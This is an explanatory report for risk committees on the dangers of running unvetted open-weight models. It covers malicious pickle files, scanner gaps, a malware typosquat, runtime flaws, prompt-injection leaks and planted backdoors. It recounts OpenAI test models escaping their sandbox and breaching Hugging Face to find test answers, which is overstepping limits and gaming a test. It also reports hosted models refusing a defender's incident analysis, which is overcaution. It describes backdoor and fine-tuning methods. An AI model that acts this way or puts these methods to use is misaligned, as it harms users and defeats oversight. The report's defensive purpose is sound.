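# Explaining the risk of unvetted open-weight AI models to the people who must accept it

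## What is an unvetted open-weight model, and why do organisations want to run one?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. It is unvetted when an organisation uses it, or is about to, without having checked its origin, files, licence and behaviour. Many unvetted models would pass every check, and the people who want to run them usually have good reasons. But until someone does the checking, nobody in the organisation knows whether their model would pass.

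### Weights, hubs and hosts

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* quotes NIST, the US standards agency, which defines a weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs". A model that reads and writes text typically has billions of them. To answer a question, a computer loads the weights from a file into memory and uses them in a very long calculation on the question's words. A person who opens the file and looks at the numbers can learn almost nothing about how the model will behave. This is a large part of why models are harder to check than ordinary software.

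Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini as hosted models, which means they keep the weights on computers they control and customers use the models over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights instead, usually on a model hub, a public website such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish and download models. Local hosting means that an organisation downloads the weights and runs them on computers it controls, whether in its own building or on servers it rents and manages.

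People often call these models "open-source", which overstates how much their developers release. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* defines an open-source model as one that comes with its weights, source code and full training data, whereas developers of the more common open-weight models withhold the training data and training code. An organisation can therefore test an open-weight model but can't look up what it was trained on.

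Organisations can also use open-weight models without running them locally. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes in *Smaller, faster, safer* how it runs Kimi and GLM, two Chinese families of open-weight models, for customers in its own data centres. A firm that uses GLM this way has a provider that hosts the model. Press coverage of "companies switching to open-weight models" tends not to distinguish between hosted and local use, which carry different risks.

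### From a hub page to a working system

A hypothetical insurer's claims team wants to run a community-modified open-weight model, meaning one that someone other than the original developer has altered and republished on a hub. The team would run it on a server that can access the claims database, and expects to save £300,000 a year compared with using a hosted model. One capable employee might get it working in an afternoon.

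The employee starts by choosing a page on the hub, which shows the publisher's name, the licence, the download count and likes from other users. *Why Self-Managed AI Models Are Blind Spots* (2025), a blog post by Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells tools for finding such models, treats this information as useful for a first glance but no substitute for proper vetting. Vetting at this point would establish who the publisher is, which original model they started from and what they changed. It would also include reading the licence, which may restrict commercial use.

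The organisation next downloads one or more very large files of weights, plus small files of settings and sometimes program code. Vetting at this stage means confirming that the files match those the publisher released, and scanning them before anyone opens them, because some files that attackers have placed on hubs run hidden code when a computer loads them.

To use the weights, the employee has to install a program that loads them and passes questions and answers back and forth. This is ordinary software, often free, with security flaws and updates like any other. A reviewer would ask whether the program came from its official source, which other machines can connect to it, and who will install the updates after the employee moves to another job.

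Finally, the employee connects the model to the claims database. Until then, it can only produce text for whoever is typing. Once connected, it can draw on customers' records, and if the team also gives it tools, it may be able to change those records or send messages. Vetting would mean limiting the model's access to the records the task needs, testing it on realistic claims, and logging what it does. These checks probably affect the size of any loss more than those at the other three steps, because a flawed model can do little damage without access to data or tools.

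### The money

Cost drives much of the current interest in open-weight models. Providers of hosted models charge by the token, a fragment of text roughly the length of a short word, so heavy use is expensive. In *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills* (Reuters, November 2026), Marchandon reported a survey by the consulting firm Capgemini of 500 executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Nearly six in ten planned to increase their use of open-weight models over the next year. Some 59% said their AI spending had run significantly over expectations or budget, by 24% on average. According to Capgemini, open-weight tokens are on average 87% cheaper than closed ones, though half the executives would keep closed models for tasks complex enough to justify the price.

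Capgemini also found that open-weight models handled 72% of the traffic on OpenRouter in September, for 27% of the spending. OpenRouter gives customers access to many companies' models through one service, so the figures show that open-weight models are popular and cheap, but not that customers host them locally. In 2025, Computer Weekly's *Execs shy away from open models and open source AI* reported a Capgemini poll of 1,607 executives in which three-quarters preferred proprietary models. Executives' attitudes seem to have shifted since then, but the two surveys used different questions, and an executive can prefer a proprietary model while planning to use more of the cheap open-weight ones.

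Among the named companies, the digital bank Revolut is the only one that clearly hosts its own models. Cybernews reported that it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and, by Revolut's own figure, cut its coding costs by 90%. TechRadar's *We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI* relays conference remarks by the bank's infrastructure lead, David Abitbol, and gives a cost of about $0.30 per million tokens with the model GLM-5.1, around a tenth of the price of comparable commercial models. Abitbol also praised the flat bill. But the bank reportedly runs 56 Nvidia B200 chips, among the most expensive available, and TechRadar notes that hardware, electricity and maintenance have probably all become bigger costs. The 90% saving on running the model may be much smaller once those costs are included.

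Other well-known examples are weaker evidence when checked against their source. SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* lists Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase as having confirmed that they run live work on Chinese open-weight models, at 60–90% below the cost of American ones. But in the same article, Airbnb says that most of its AI runs on US-made models and that its limited use of Chinese ones goes through approved American vendors, which isn't local hosting. The article includes no statement from Uber, so a careful board paper would leave Uber out.

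Coinbase's claim comes from a post by its chief executive, Brian Armstrong. EconDash's *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low* quotes him on "experimenting with defaulting to open weight models" through a gateway, an internal system that passes each request to a model, wherever that model runs. The company cut its AI spending "nearly in half", but the report from *The Information* quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *Precarious Times* (2026) credits "various measures", including the cheaper default models.

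Whether a smaller organisation would save anything depends on which model it needs. *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, from the research institute imec, compares models on the same 64 coding tasks across a range of hardware. A model small enough for a single graphics chip solved about a third of the tasks, and the best hosted model solved 40. The largest open-weight model also solved 40, but needed a machine with eight B200 chips. The consultancy ML6 estimates the full cost of a private assistant of moderate size, on rented hardware, at about $8,000 a month ($96,000 a year), and of a single GLM-5.2-class system without full backup at $35,000 a month ($420,000 a year). So the insurer's £300,000 saving is believable if a moderate model can do the claims work and the current bill is large. If the work needs one of the biggest models, running it could cost about as much as the team hopes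 to save.

### Control over data, versions and supply

Some organisations would choose local hosting even at equal cost, because it gives them more control over their data. Text sent to a hosted model passes through another company's computers and is subject to that company's policies and its country's laws. Entrepreneur cites the US CLOUD Act, under which a provider subject to American law may have to hand over data stored in Europe. Providers can also tighten their retention policies at short notice. Anthropic, for example, required 30-day retention of customer data for its model Fable 5 so that it could investigate misuse. With local hosting, claims records need never leave the insurer's systems, though the insurer still needs to protect them from everyone inside those systems and anyone who breaks in.

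A downloaded model also stays the same until the organisation running it replaces it. Providers update hosted models on their own schedule, and an update can change the format or quality of the answers, so customers have to repeat their tests. An insurer that has tested a downloaded model on several hundred old claims can keep relying on those results only if it also keeps the surrounding software and settings unchanged, because changing either can alter the output.

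Organisations also want to avoid depending on a provider, a worry that was fairly abstract until June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that an order on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that general access to Fable was back by 1 July. Customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which kept working, but a process built and tested around Fable lost its model for nearly three weeks.

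A local copy would have kept running, but governments can restrict local copies too. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported in July that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. A copy already on the insurer's server would still work under a ban, but using it could become unlawful.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face found its own use for a local model that summer. According to Forlini's (2026) timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, from 9 to 13 July, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face did not know at the time who was responsible. OpenAI identified its models as the source on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach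 of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The intruders left a log of more than 17,000 events, too many for people to read quickly. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first sent this material to hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because a defender pasting in attack commands looks much like an attacker. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Forlini. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials it referred to left Hugging Face's systems.

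Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable local model "vetted and ready before an incident". An organisation that starts looking for a model during an attack will probably run an unvetted one. Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, so it has an obvious interest in them, but it also said that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to models without the restrictive filters. This solves the problem of refusals, at least for Hugging Face, but sensitive data would still have to go to a provider.

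The company also found no evidence that the intruders had tampered with the public models on its hub, and it verified that its own published software was clean. These findings are reassuring about that break-in, but they don't cover what ordinary account holders may have uploaded, and the insurer's community-modified model comes from one of those account holders.

### What the organisation takes over

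The price of a hosted model covers work that the customer rarely sees. An organisation that moves to local hosting either does this work itself or goes without it.

Patching is the clearest example. A provider fixes its servers and models without any work from its customers. On the insurer's server, someone has to follow the security notices for the software that runs the model and install the fixes. The weights don't change until someone replaces them with a newer version, which makes testing worthwhile but also means that any faults remain until then.

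An organisation that runs its own model also becomes responsible for monitoring it. Hosted services generally include central controls that show which models are in use and who can access them. Palo Alto Networks points out that a model a developer has installed on a virtual machine has no such controls unless someone builds them.

Safeguards are the layers that stop a model from producing harmful output or helping with an attack. Anthropic described thousands of hours of outside and internal testing for Fable 5's safeguards, along with monitoring to catch people who get around them. A local model has only the safeguards its developer trained into it and any the organisation adds. A modified copy may lack even the trained-in safeguards. Forkast cites a May 2026 investigation by the *Financial Times* and the company Alice, which showed that a free tool could strip the protections from major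 open-weight models in minutes.

A business customer of a hosted model has a contract it can enforce against the provider, and some providers promise to cover certain copyright claims. GLM-5.2 comes under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use and disclaims all liability. If a local model reproduces another company's text in a published document, the organisation that ran it will most likely face the claim alone.

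Vendors and open-model advocates disagree about how much all this adds to the risk. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", though Anthropic sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in that view. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, replied that all advanced models have vulnerabilities and that people can fix the ones they can see, Cybernews reported. Gilbert is right that visibility helps, but a fix published on a hub protects the insurer only once an employee notices and installs it. Gilbert also holds the business responsible for securing what it deploys. Some of the £300,000 the claims team hopes to save now pays a provider to do this work.

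### Shadow AI

All of this assumes that the organisation knows about the model. Shadow AI is AI that staff use without the organisation's approval or knowledge, and it is especially hard to detect when the model runs locally. Someone who uses an unapproved hosted model sends regular traffic to a recognisable address and often claims a subscription on expenses. Someone who runs a small local model, perhaps a developer on their own workstation, downloads it once and may generate no external traffic after that. There is also no supplier or invoice to alert the purchasing department, which is often the first to notice a new system. Palo Alto Networks describes experiments of this kind ending up in live use without a security review, and gives the example of a model that sorts customer support tickets and so handles personal data that no one is tracking.

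Good figures on the use of unapproved local models are hard to find because people who hide their use don't report it, and organisations can't count models they haven't found. The closest recent figure comes from a 2026 survey by the software vendor Gravitee, cited by Forkast, in which 90% of 750 senior technology leaders had unmonitored AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves) in live operation. This includes agents built on both hosted and local models, and some that management approved but then failed to monitor. The figure suggests that oversight of AI is generally poor, but it doesn't measure how many unapproved local models are in use. A risk committee can find that number for its own organisation only by having the organisation's machines searched and the staff asked.

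## What can happen when someone downloads and loads a model?

Loading a model means opening its files with the software that will run it. If an attacker has tampered with one of the files, or knows of a flaw in the software, the attacker's program may run as the model loads, before anyone has asked the model a question. That program usually has the same access as the person who loaded the model, which on the insurer's server could include the claims database.

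### Files that run code when opened

AI developers have long saved models in pickle, a file format built into Python, the programming language most of them use. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved, and the computer follows them when someone opens the file. Most of the instructions do routine work such as putting numbers into tables. But an instruction can also run almost any function available to Python, including the one that passes commands to the operating system. Developers of unusual models rely on this flexibility, but an attacker can use it to run a command as soon as somebody opens the file. The model may then load and work normally, giving the user no reason to suspect anything.

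Security specialists have known about this for years, but pickle is still in use. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories (the folders that hold a model's files) that were less than a year old and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. An organisation that rejects every pickle file will therefore lose some respectable models.

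Attackers do use the format. In 2024 the security company JFrog counted about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites another team that found 91 in three months of monitoring. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that this team scanned about 760,000 models. That is roughly one malicious model in 8,000, counting only those the team's tool could recognise. Hugging Face has grown a great deal since then, so these counts are better evidence that malicious models exist than of how common they are today.

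Safetensors, the usual replacement for pickle, stores only numbers and a short description of their layout. The file contains no instructions for the loading software to run, so the pickle attack doesn't work. GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own machines, also limits a file to data. If the insurer accepts only these two formats, it removes most of the risk from code hidden in the weights file. It still has to worry about the other files in the download, bugs in the software that reads the weights, and who published the model. Neither format affects what the model has learned, so a backdoor in the weights would remain.

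Users can also get partial protection by opening pickle files with a restricted loader, which allows only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, one of the main libraries for running models, now does this by default. Restricted loaders block some harmless models, and one called PickleBall blocked 51 of 252 in a test that Qin and colleagues cite. Pradhan and colleagues, whose malicious pickle files got past ten scanners and four hubs in tests, report that one of their attacks also defeats PyTorch's loader.

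### When data turns back into code

Avoiding pickle is not always enough, because some software reads a plain data file and builds a program from it. In 2025, Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano compared how five major software libraries and five hubs handle shared models. They then manually searched the source code of two tools whose developers advertised safer loading, looking for ways around the checks. The tools were Keras, a widely used library for building models, and Skops, a Hugging Face tool for sharing simpler statistical models.

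Researchers found six previously unknown flaws, three in Keras and three in Skops, that let a model file run code of the attacker's choosing. A Keras file lists the parts of a model by name, and Keras looks up each name and builds that part. When the researchers listed the name of an ordinary Python function that starts other programs, Keras ran it. In another case, Keras silently ignored a user's request for "safe mode" when opening an older type of file. Two of the Skops flaws arose because the software checked one piece of information and then acted on a different one.

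The developers have fixed all six, but the fixes protect only people who install them. The researchers noticed that Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most of the newer ones. Google's security team, which handled the Keras reports, told the researchers that loading an untrusted model is like running untrusted code, because "models are code".

These results don't apply directly to safetensors, which the team left for future work. A safetensors file gives an attacker much less to exploit because it holds only the weights, while a Keras or Skops file describes a whole model.

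### Program files that come with the model

If a model has a new internal design, standard software may not be able to run it from the weights alone, so the developers publish Python files that supply the missing steps. To load such a model, the user turns on a setting, called "trust_remote_code" in one popular library, and the library downloads and runs those files. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, came with such files. An attacker could put harmful code in the Python files whatever format the weights are in.

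*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) measured how common custom loading code is on five model hubs. The study identified repositories with such code from their tags and file names, and reviewed what each hub was doing about it as of October 2025.

| Hub | Repositories | With custom loading code | Checks the hub documented |
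|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) | Automatic scans of every upload |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) | No automatic scans |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) | No automatic scans |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | No automatic scans; asks users whether they trust the source |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | Maintainers review each contribution |

Pradhan and colleagues reported in July 2026 that OpenCSG uses a scanner, so its row may be out of date. The percentages for the three large hubs are small, but they amount to about 46,000 repositories. None of the five hubs ran the custom code in a fully isolated environment to protect users.

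The researchers then found that 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files in these repositories could run during loading, and they ran several automatic checkers on those files. On Hugging Face, a checker called Bandit found at least one weakness in 7.7% of the repositories with custom code, but about 80% of its findings concerned poor error handling, which is careless but rarely dangerous. Another checker, Semgrep, flagged 4.6% of the repositories, mostly for opening files in unsafe ways, including with pickle. A search for known malware patterns matched 7% of the repositories, but more than four-fifths of the matches were to the signature of a 3D graphics format.

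Siddiq and colleagues show how often a model requires its users to run a stranger's code, and that the code is often sloppy. They did not find clear evidence of malware, but one common weakness seems especially relevant to vetting. Some of the files download further material from Hugging Face without checking that it is what the developer intended, so somebody could change that material after a reviewer had approved the repository.

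### What file scanners catch and miss

Hugging Face scans uploads with its own tools and those of outside security companies, and shows users the results. This is more than the other hubs in the table offer. But most scanners look for known warning signs, many of which also appear in harmless models.

Qin and colleagues tested their new scanner, DITTO, and three established ones on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle-based models. Hugging Face uses PickleScan, one of the established scanners.

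| Scanner | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed | Models it could not scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 28.7% | 0% | 1.7% |
| ModelScan | 4.9% | 8.4% | 20.7% |
| Fickling | 99.5% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| DITTO | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |

The first two columns cover only the models that each scanner managed to read, which makes PickleScan look better than it is. Seven malicious examples had unusual packaging that none of the three established scanners could read. DITTO's figures come from its own developers' test. DITTO relies on an AI model to judge the purpose of a file's instructions, and when the researchers swapped in a smaller AI model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious models.

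The false alarms also appear on the live hub. Of 8,859 pickle files in popular repositories that had a Hugging Face result, 2,998 were labeled "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that use an ordinary Python function also used in attacks. Popular repositories may well contain less malware than the rest of the hub, so "unsafe" labels elsewhere could be right more often.

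Hugging Face can also label a dangerous file "Safe". With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded files that exploited the six flaws they had found, several weeks after the flaws had become public. Hugging Face labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and one never received a final label. The two "Safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported, so the label meant only that no scanner had flagged them. In the same test, Hugging Face labelled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe".

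Such scanners also focus on the model file and largely ignore the Python files beside it. Siddiq and colleagues ran four of them on the repositories with custom code, and none flagged anything in the code that runs during loading.

Board papers should treat large totals from scanning companies with some care. By April 2025, Protect AI, one of Hugging Face's scanning partners, had identified 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to a Hugging Face report cited by Digregorio and colleagues. These are alerts, and the counts above include at most hundreds of confirmed cases.

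### Copied names: the Open-OSS case

On 7 May 2026 HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, found malware in the Hugging Face repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter and published its analysis the same day in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attack is the best-documented recent one through a hub, and it didn't depend on any trick with file formats.

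Privacy Filter is a real OpenAI release. The attackers copied OpenAI's description page almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation, and published it under an account name that sounds plausible for an open-source project. Their one important change was to add an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

The script printed fake training messages so that it looked like a normal model loader. Meanwhile, it fetched a command from a public text-sharing website, so the attackers could change the attack at any time without touching the repository. On Windows, the command ran without opening a window and downloaded further programs. These requested administrator rights and set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore the last program in the chain. That program stole passwords and login cookies saved in browsers, cryptocurrency wallets, Discord accounts, and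 credentials for remote access and file transfer. It also took screenshots and sent everything to the attackers. On Mac and Linux computers, the hidden command failed.

In under 18 hours the repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer believes the attackers almost certainly inflated these numbers. All but 10 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two patterns, with 504 combining a first name, a surname and digits, and 153 combining an adjective, a noun and digits. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account, all from 24 April, with a nearly identical script and names borrowed from popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Hugging Face removed Open-OSS/privacy-filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

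The download count and likes made a malicious copy look like a popular release. The malware was in a script, not in the weights, so requiring safetensors would not have protected anyone who followed the instructions on the page. The 244,000 figure counts downloads, not victims. Many of the downloads were probably automated, some people may have downloaded the files without running the script, and HiddenLayer gives no figure for how many ran it.

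### Reused names

An attacker can also take over a name that once belonged to a genuine publisher. Software often identifies a Hugging Face model only by its account name and model name. If the owner deletes the account, somebody else can register the same name and put different files at the old address. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, showed that this worked against AI platforms run by Google and Microsoft, which let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. The researchers registered the name of a deleted account whose model was still in the catalogue on Google's platform. Once the platform deployed their replacement, they gained access to the environment running it, SecurityWeek reported.

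Moving a model to a new account creates a similar risk. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, but if the old account disappears and someone else recreates it with a model of the same name, requests go to that person's model instead, as SC Media explained. Users may not notice, because the old name works throughout. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) describes a related weakness on Hugging Face, where another account could claim the web address of a small application after its owner had deleted the application.

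These were all demonstrations by researchers. The insurer would be exposed if its server fetched the model by name each time it restarted, because the files might no longer be the ones somebody had checked.

### Flaws in the software that runs models

Much of the software that runs local models depends on llama.cpp, a free program built into Ollama, LM Studio and hundreds of smaller products. In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) report that their employer, the data security company Cyera, found ten flaws in an audit of llama.cpp. When they checked on 1 June, five had no fix, including the two most serious, which score 9.2 out of 10 on the current version of the standard severity scale and 8.1 on the previous one.

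Both of these flaws involve an option that saves on expensive graphics-chip memory. An operator can set the llama.cpp server to unload the model after a quiet period. If a request is still in progress when this happens, the server keeps using memory it has already released. Tokarev and Itach sent requests that were the right size to fill that memory with their own data. Roughly one attempt in a hundred worked, which gave them some control over what the server read next. They did not take over the server, which would have needed further steps, but they ran their own code through a different flaw, in sample code that many Android apps had copied.

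The severity score is a poor guide to whether a particular organisation is exposed. An attacker can exploit the two server flaws only if they can send requests to the server and the operator has turned on the unloading option. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631*, an advisory on one of the flaws, adds that the attacker must act within a narrow window of time and that systems without the option are unaffected. The insurer could remove this risk by turning the option off, but someone there would have to know about it.

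The llama.cpp server requires no password by default and typically accepts connections from other machines. According to Cyera's *Local AI Security Fragility*, trouble is most likely on a shared internal server that many teams' applications can reach. Cyera has also found flaws in other local software. Its *Bleeding Llama* describes a critical one in Ollama that let a person obtain data from the program's memory without logging in.

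For a risk committee, how slowly llama.cpp was repaired may matter more than either flaw. Cyera began reporting problems in July 2025, and the maintainers closed several of the reports without a fix. Cyera eventually published its own patches for the five that remained. On 12 August 2026, Red Hat's tracking page, *CVE-2026-43631 llama.cpp* (2026), still showed no fixed version for that flaw.

The maintainers see their responsibilities more narrowly. According to llama.cpp's *Security Policy*, volunteers maintain the project on a "reasonable-effort basis". They advise people to run untrusted models only in an isolated environment and to keep the server away from untrusted networks, and they don't count problems covered by that advice as vulnerabilities. This might explain some of the closed reports, though Tokarev and Itach don't give the maintainers' reasons. The position is fair for volunteers,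 but it means the insurer would have no supplier it could require to fix the program by a certain date.

### Why local hosting alone does not stop data leaving

Hosting a model locally keeps data away from an outside model provider, but the software around the model can still send the data elsewhere. PromptArmor's *Local models do not stop data exfiltration* gives an example from Ollama, whose chat window displayed web-page code that a model had written.

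In the insurer's case, a fraudster might send in a claim form with hidden instructions in its text. The model reads the form, follows the instructions, and includes in its answer an image from the fraudster's website, with a customer's details in the image's web address. When the chat window tries to load the image, it sends those details to the fraudster. The model stays on the insurer's server throughout, and the attack would work the same way with a hosted model.

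PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, lists 20 flaws it found in business software, none of which depended on where the model ran. The company chose the 20 itself, so the list can't show how common the problem is, but it seems right that moving the model wouldn't prevent this kind of leak. Stopping the leak requires fixing the chat window or blocking its connections to outside addresses. Malware can also send data out over an ordinary internet connection, as the Open-OSS program did.

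### What an incident would mean for the business

Suppose the insurer's employee had run the Open-OSS script on a Windows laptop. HiddenLayer advises treating such a machine as fully compromised, and wiping and rebuilding it instead of trying to clean it. The employee should not log into anything from the laptop until it has been rebuilt, because the malware could steal the new login too. Someone also has to replace every password, access key and login session that was on the machine.

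The stolen credentials are likely to cost more than the laptop, because they work on other systems. An employee who sets up models may well have saved logins for email, the company's cloud account and the claims database. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* points out that an attacker who steals a login cookie, which keeps a user signed in, can get past the second login step that many firms require. The magazine also cites figures from the security company KELA, which traced at least 347 million stolen credentials to about 3.9 million machines infected with password-stealing programs, an average of about 90 per machine. One experiment with a model could therefore lead to an investigation of dozens of systems, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

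HiddenLayer names no organisation that went through this sequence after the Open-OSS attack, so a board paper should present it as plausible rather than as a known loss. The investigators would have to establish whether anyone had used the stolen logins before the insurer replaced them. If the logs showed that someone had copied claims records, or were too poor to rule it out, the insurer might have to notify its customers. UK data protection law generally allows 72 hours to report a serious breach of personal data to the regulator, so the insurer could have to report before it knew which customers were affected.

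## Can a model that loads safely still cause harm?

Yes. A file scan looks for hidden code and doesn't test how the model behaves. A safetensors file contains no code, but its weights could still make the model reveal a password in certain circumstances.

Security teams worry most about backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or situation triggers it; otherwise, the model works normally. When Microsoft announced a backdoor scanner in February 2026, it described a backdoor as a learned instruction to do what the attacker chose if a particular phrase appears. The trigger could also be a customer's name, a date or a routine error message.

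### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Suppose the insurer tests its claims model on several hundred old claims. The test will show whether the model is generally bad at handling claims, but it will reveal a backdoor only if one of those claims contains the trigger. If the trigger is an invented policy reference that a fraudster plans to use next year, no old claim contains it, so the team won't find the backdoor however many old claims it tries.

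Finding the trigger by brute force is impractical. If a model recognises 100,000 different tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences of just three tokens (100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000). A tester who tried a million of them every second would need more than 30 years to try them all. The tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared, which is hard if the model only approves a claim it should have queried.

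Tests of general ability don't help much to detect backdoors either. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, planted backdoors in copies of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B and ran standard tests without the trigger. On problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, the original scored 65.8% and two altered copies 65.4% and 65.8%. On 88 computer tasks, the original completed 41 and each altered copy 37. With one attempt per task, a gap of four could easily be chance. A customer with only the altered copy would also have nothing to compare it with.

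An organisation also cannot count on removing a backdoor by training the model further. Microsoft cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors that researchers had planted.

### What altered models did in tests

The security company ProjectDiscovery ran the demonstration closest to an ordinary company's situation. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, its researchers used a public dataset and a rented graphics chip to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model. They then ran the model inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. When the trigger appeared, the model handed over the project's credentials. The researchers wrote that "almost nothing you run today would notice".

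The leak depended on the model having access to the credentials and running inside an agent that acted on its output. The user controls both conditions.

Planting a backdoor is also cheap. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, did it by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. Ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that the work cost under $100 and took about an hour. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

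Microsoft published two pieces of research on the subject in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned training data and checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Zeng and colleagues changed a handful of a model's neurons, the small units that each do one part of its calculation, without training the model at all.

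Researchers planted a command in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for operating computers, by editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. The model produced the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions that contained a trigger. In more than 2,000 sessions without the trigger, it never produced the complete command. The trigger could be in the user's request or in something the model read while working, such as a server's name.

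TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes this happening in a working agent. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, asked an altered Nemotron model to repair a web server. It worked as expected for three turns. Then the server returned a common error, "connection refused", and the model told the computer to download and run an outside program.

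The 98.8% figure, however, comes from recorded sessions in which the researchers checked whether the model would produce the command next. The command in those tests printed a harmless line of text. Results also varied between models. On Qwen3.6-27B, the attack worked in 51% of sessions when the edit was fitted with the same small number of examples, and in 83.7% with about a hundred times as many.

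An attacker also has to make the model format the command correctly, because agent software ignores commands in the wrong format. When the researchers tried one altered Qwen model with three agents, it produced the complete command correctly in 26%, 75% and 40% of triggered sessions. The 40% was for an agent whose format the researchers had not used when editing the model. An attacker who knows nothing about the insurer's software would therefore often fail, but might need to succeed only once.

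*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, describes a backdoor in a different part of the model. Some newer models have a built-in memory, a large table of learned values that they look up as they work. The researchers changed 0.019% of the weights in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, all in the parts that feed this memory into the rest of the model. The backdoor switched off the model's refusals. They tested it on two standard collections of harmful requests, with a separately altered copy of the model for each. With the trigger, the copies gave harmful answers to 47.8% of one collection and 64.0% of the other. Without it, the figures were 0.9% and 0.0%.

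For most businesses, a claims assistant that can be made to answer dangerous questions is a smaller worry than one that leaks credentials. The more useful lesson from BadEngram is that a reviewer who confirmed that the main body of the model was unchanged, but didn't check the memory components, would have passed the altered copy. Fogel and colleagues supply a tool that checks those components before the model loads.

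All these attacks require someone to change the weights, and anyone can easily do this to a copy of a model and publish it on a hub. Zeng and colleagues describe how the company Mithril Security uploaded an altered model to Hugging Face in 2023 that gave one chosen false answer but otherwise kept its normal test scores. Changing an official release is much harder because an attacker would need a stolen account or access to the developer's systems.

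Planting a backdoor is also starting to require less skill. In February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came up with the central idea behind the neuron edits by itself. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) describes a test in which five AI models were told in plain language to plant backdoors by editing weights directly, without running the target model or seeing any of its data. All five succeeded on a very small model that recognizes handwritten digits. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on the other two targets, an image classifier and a small language model that sorted news stories. All three targets are far smaller than any model the insurer would use, so the result is more an early warning than a present threat.

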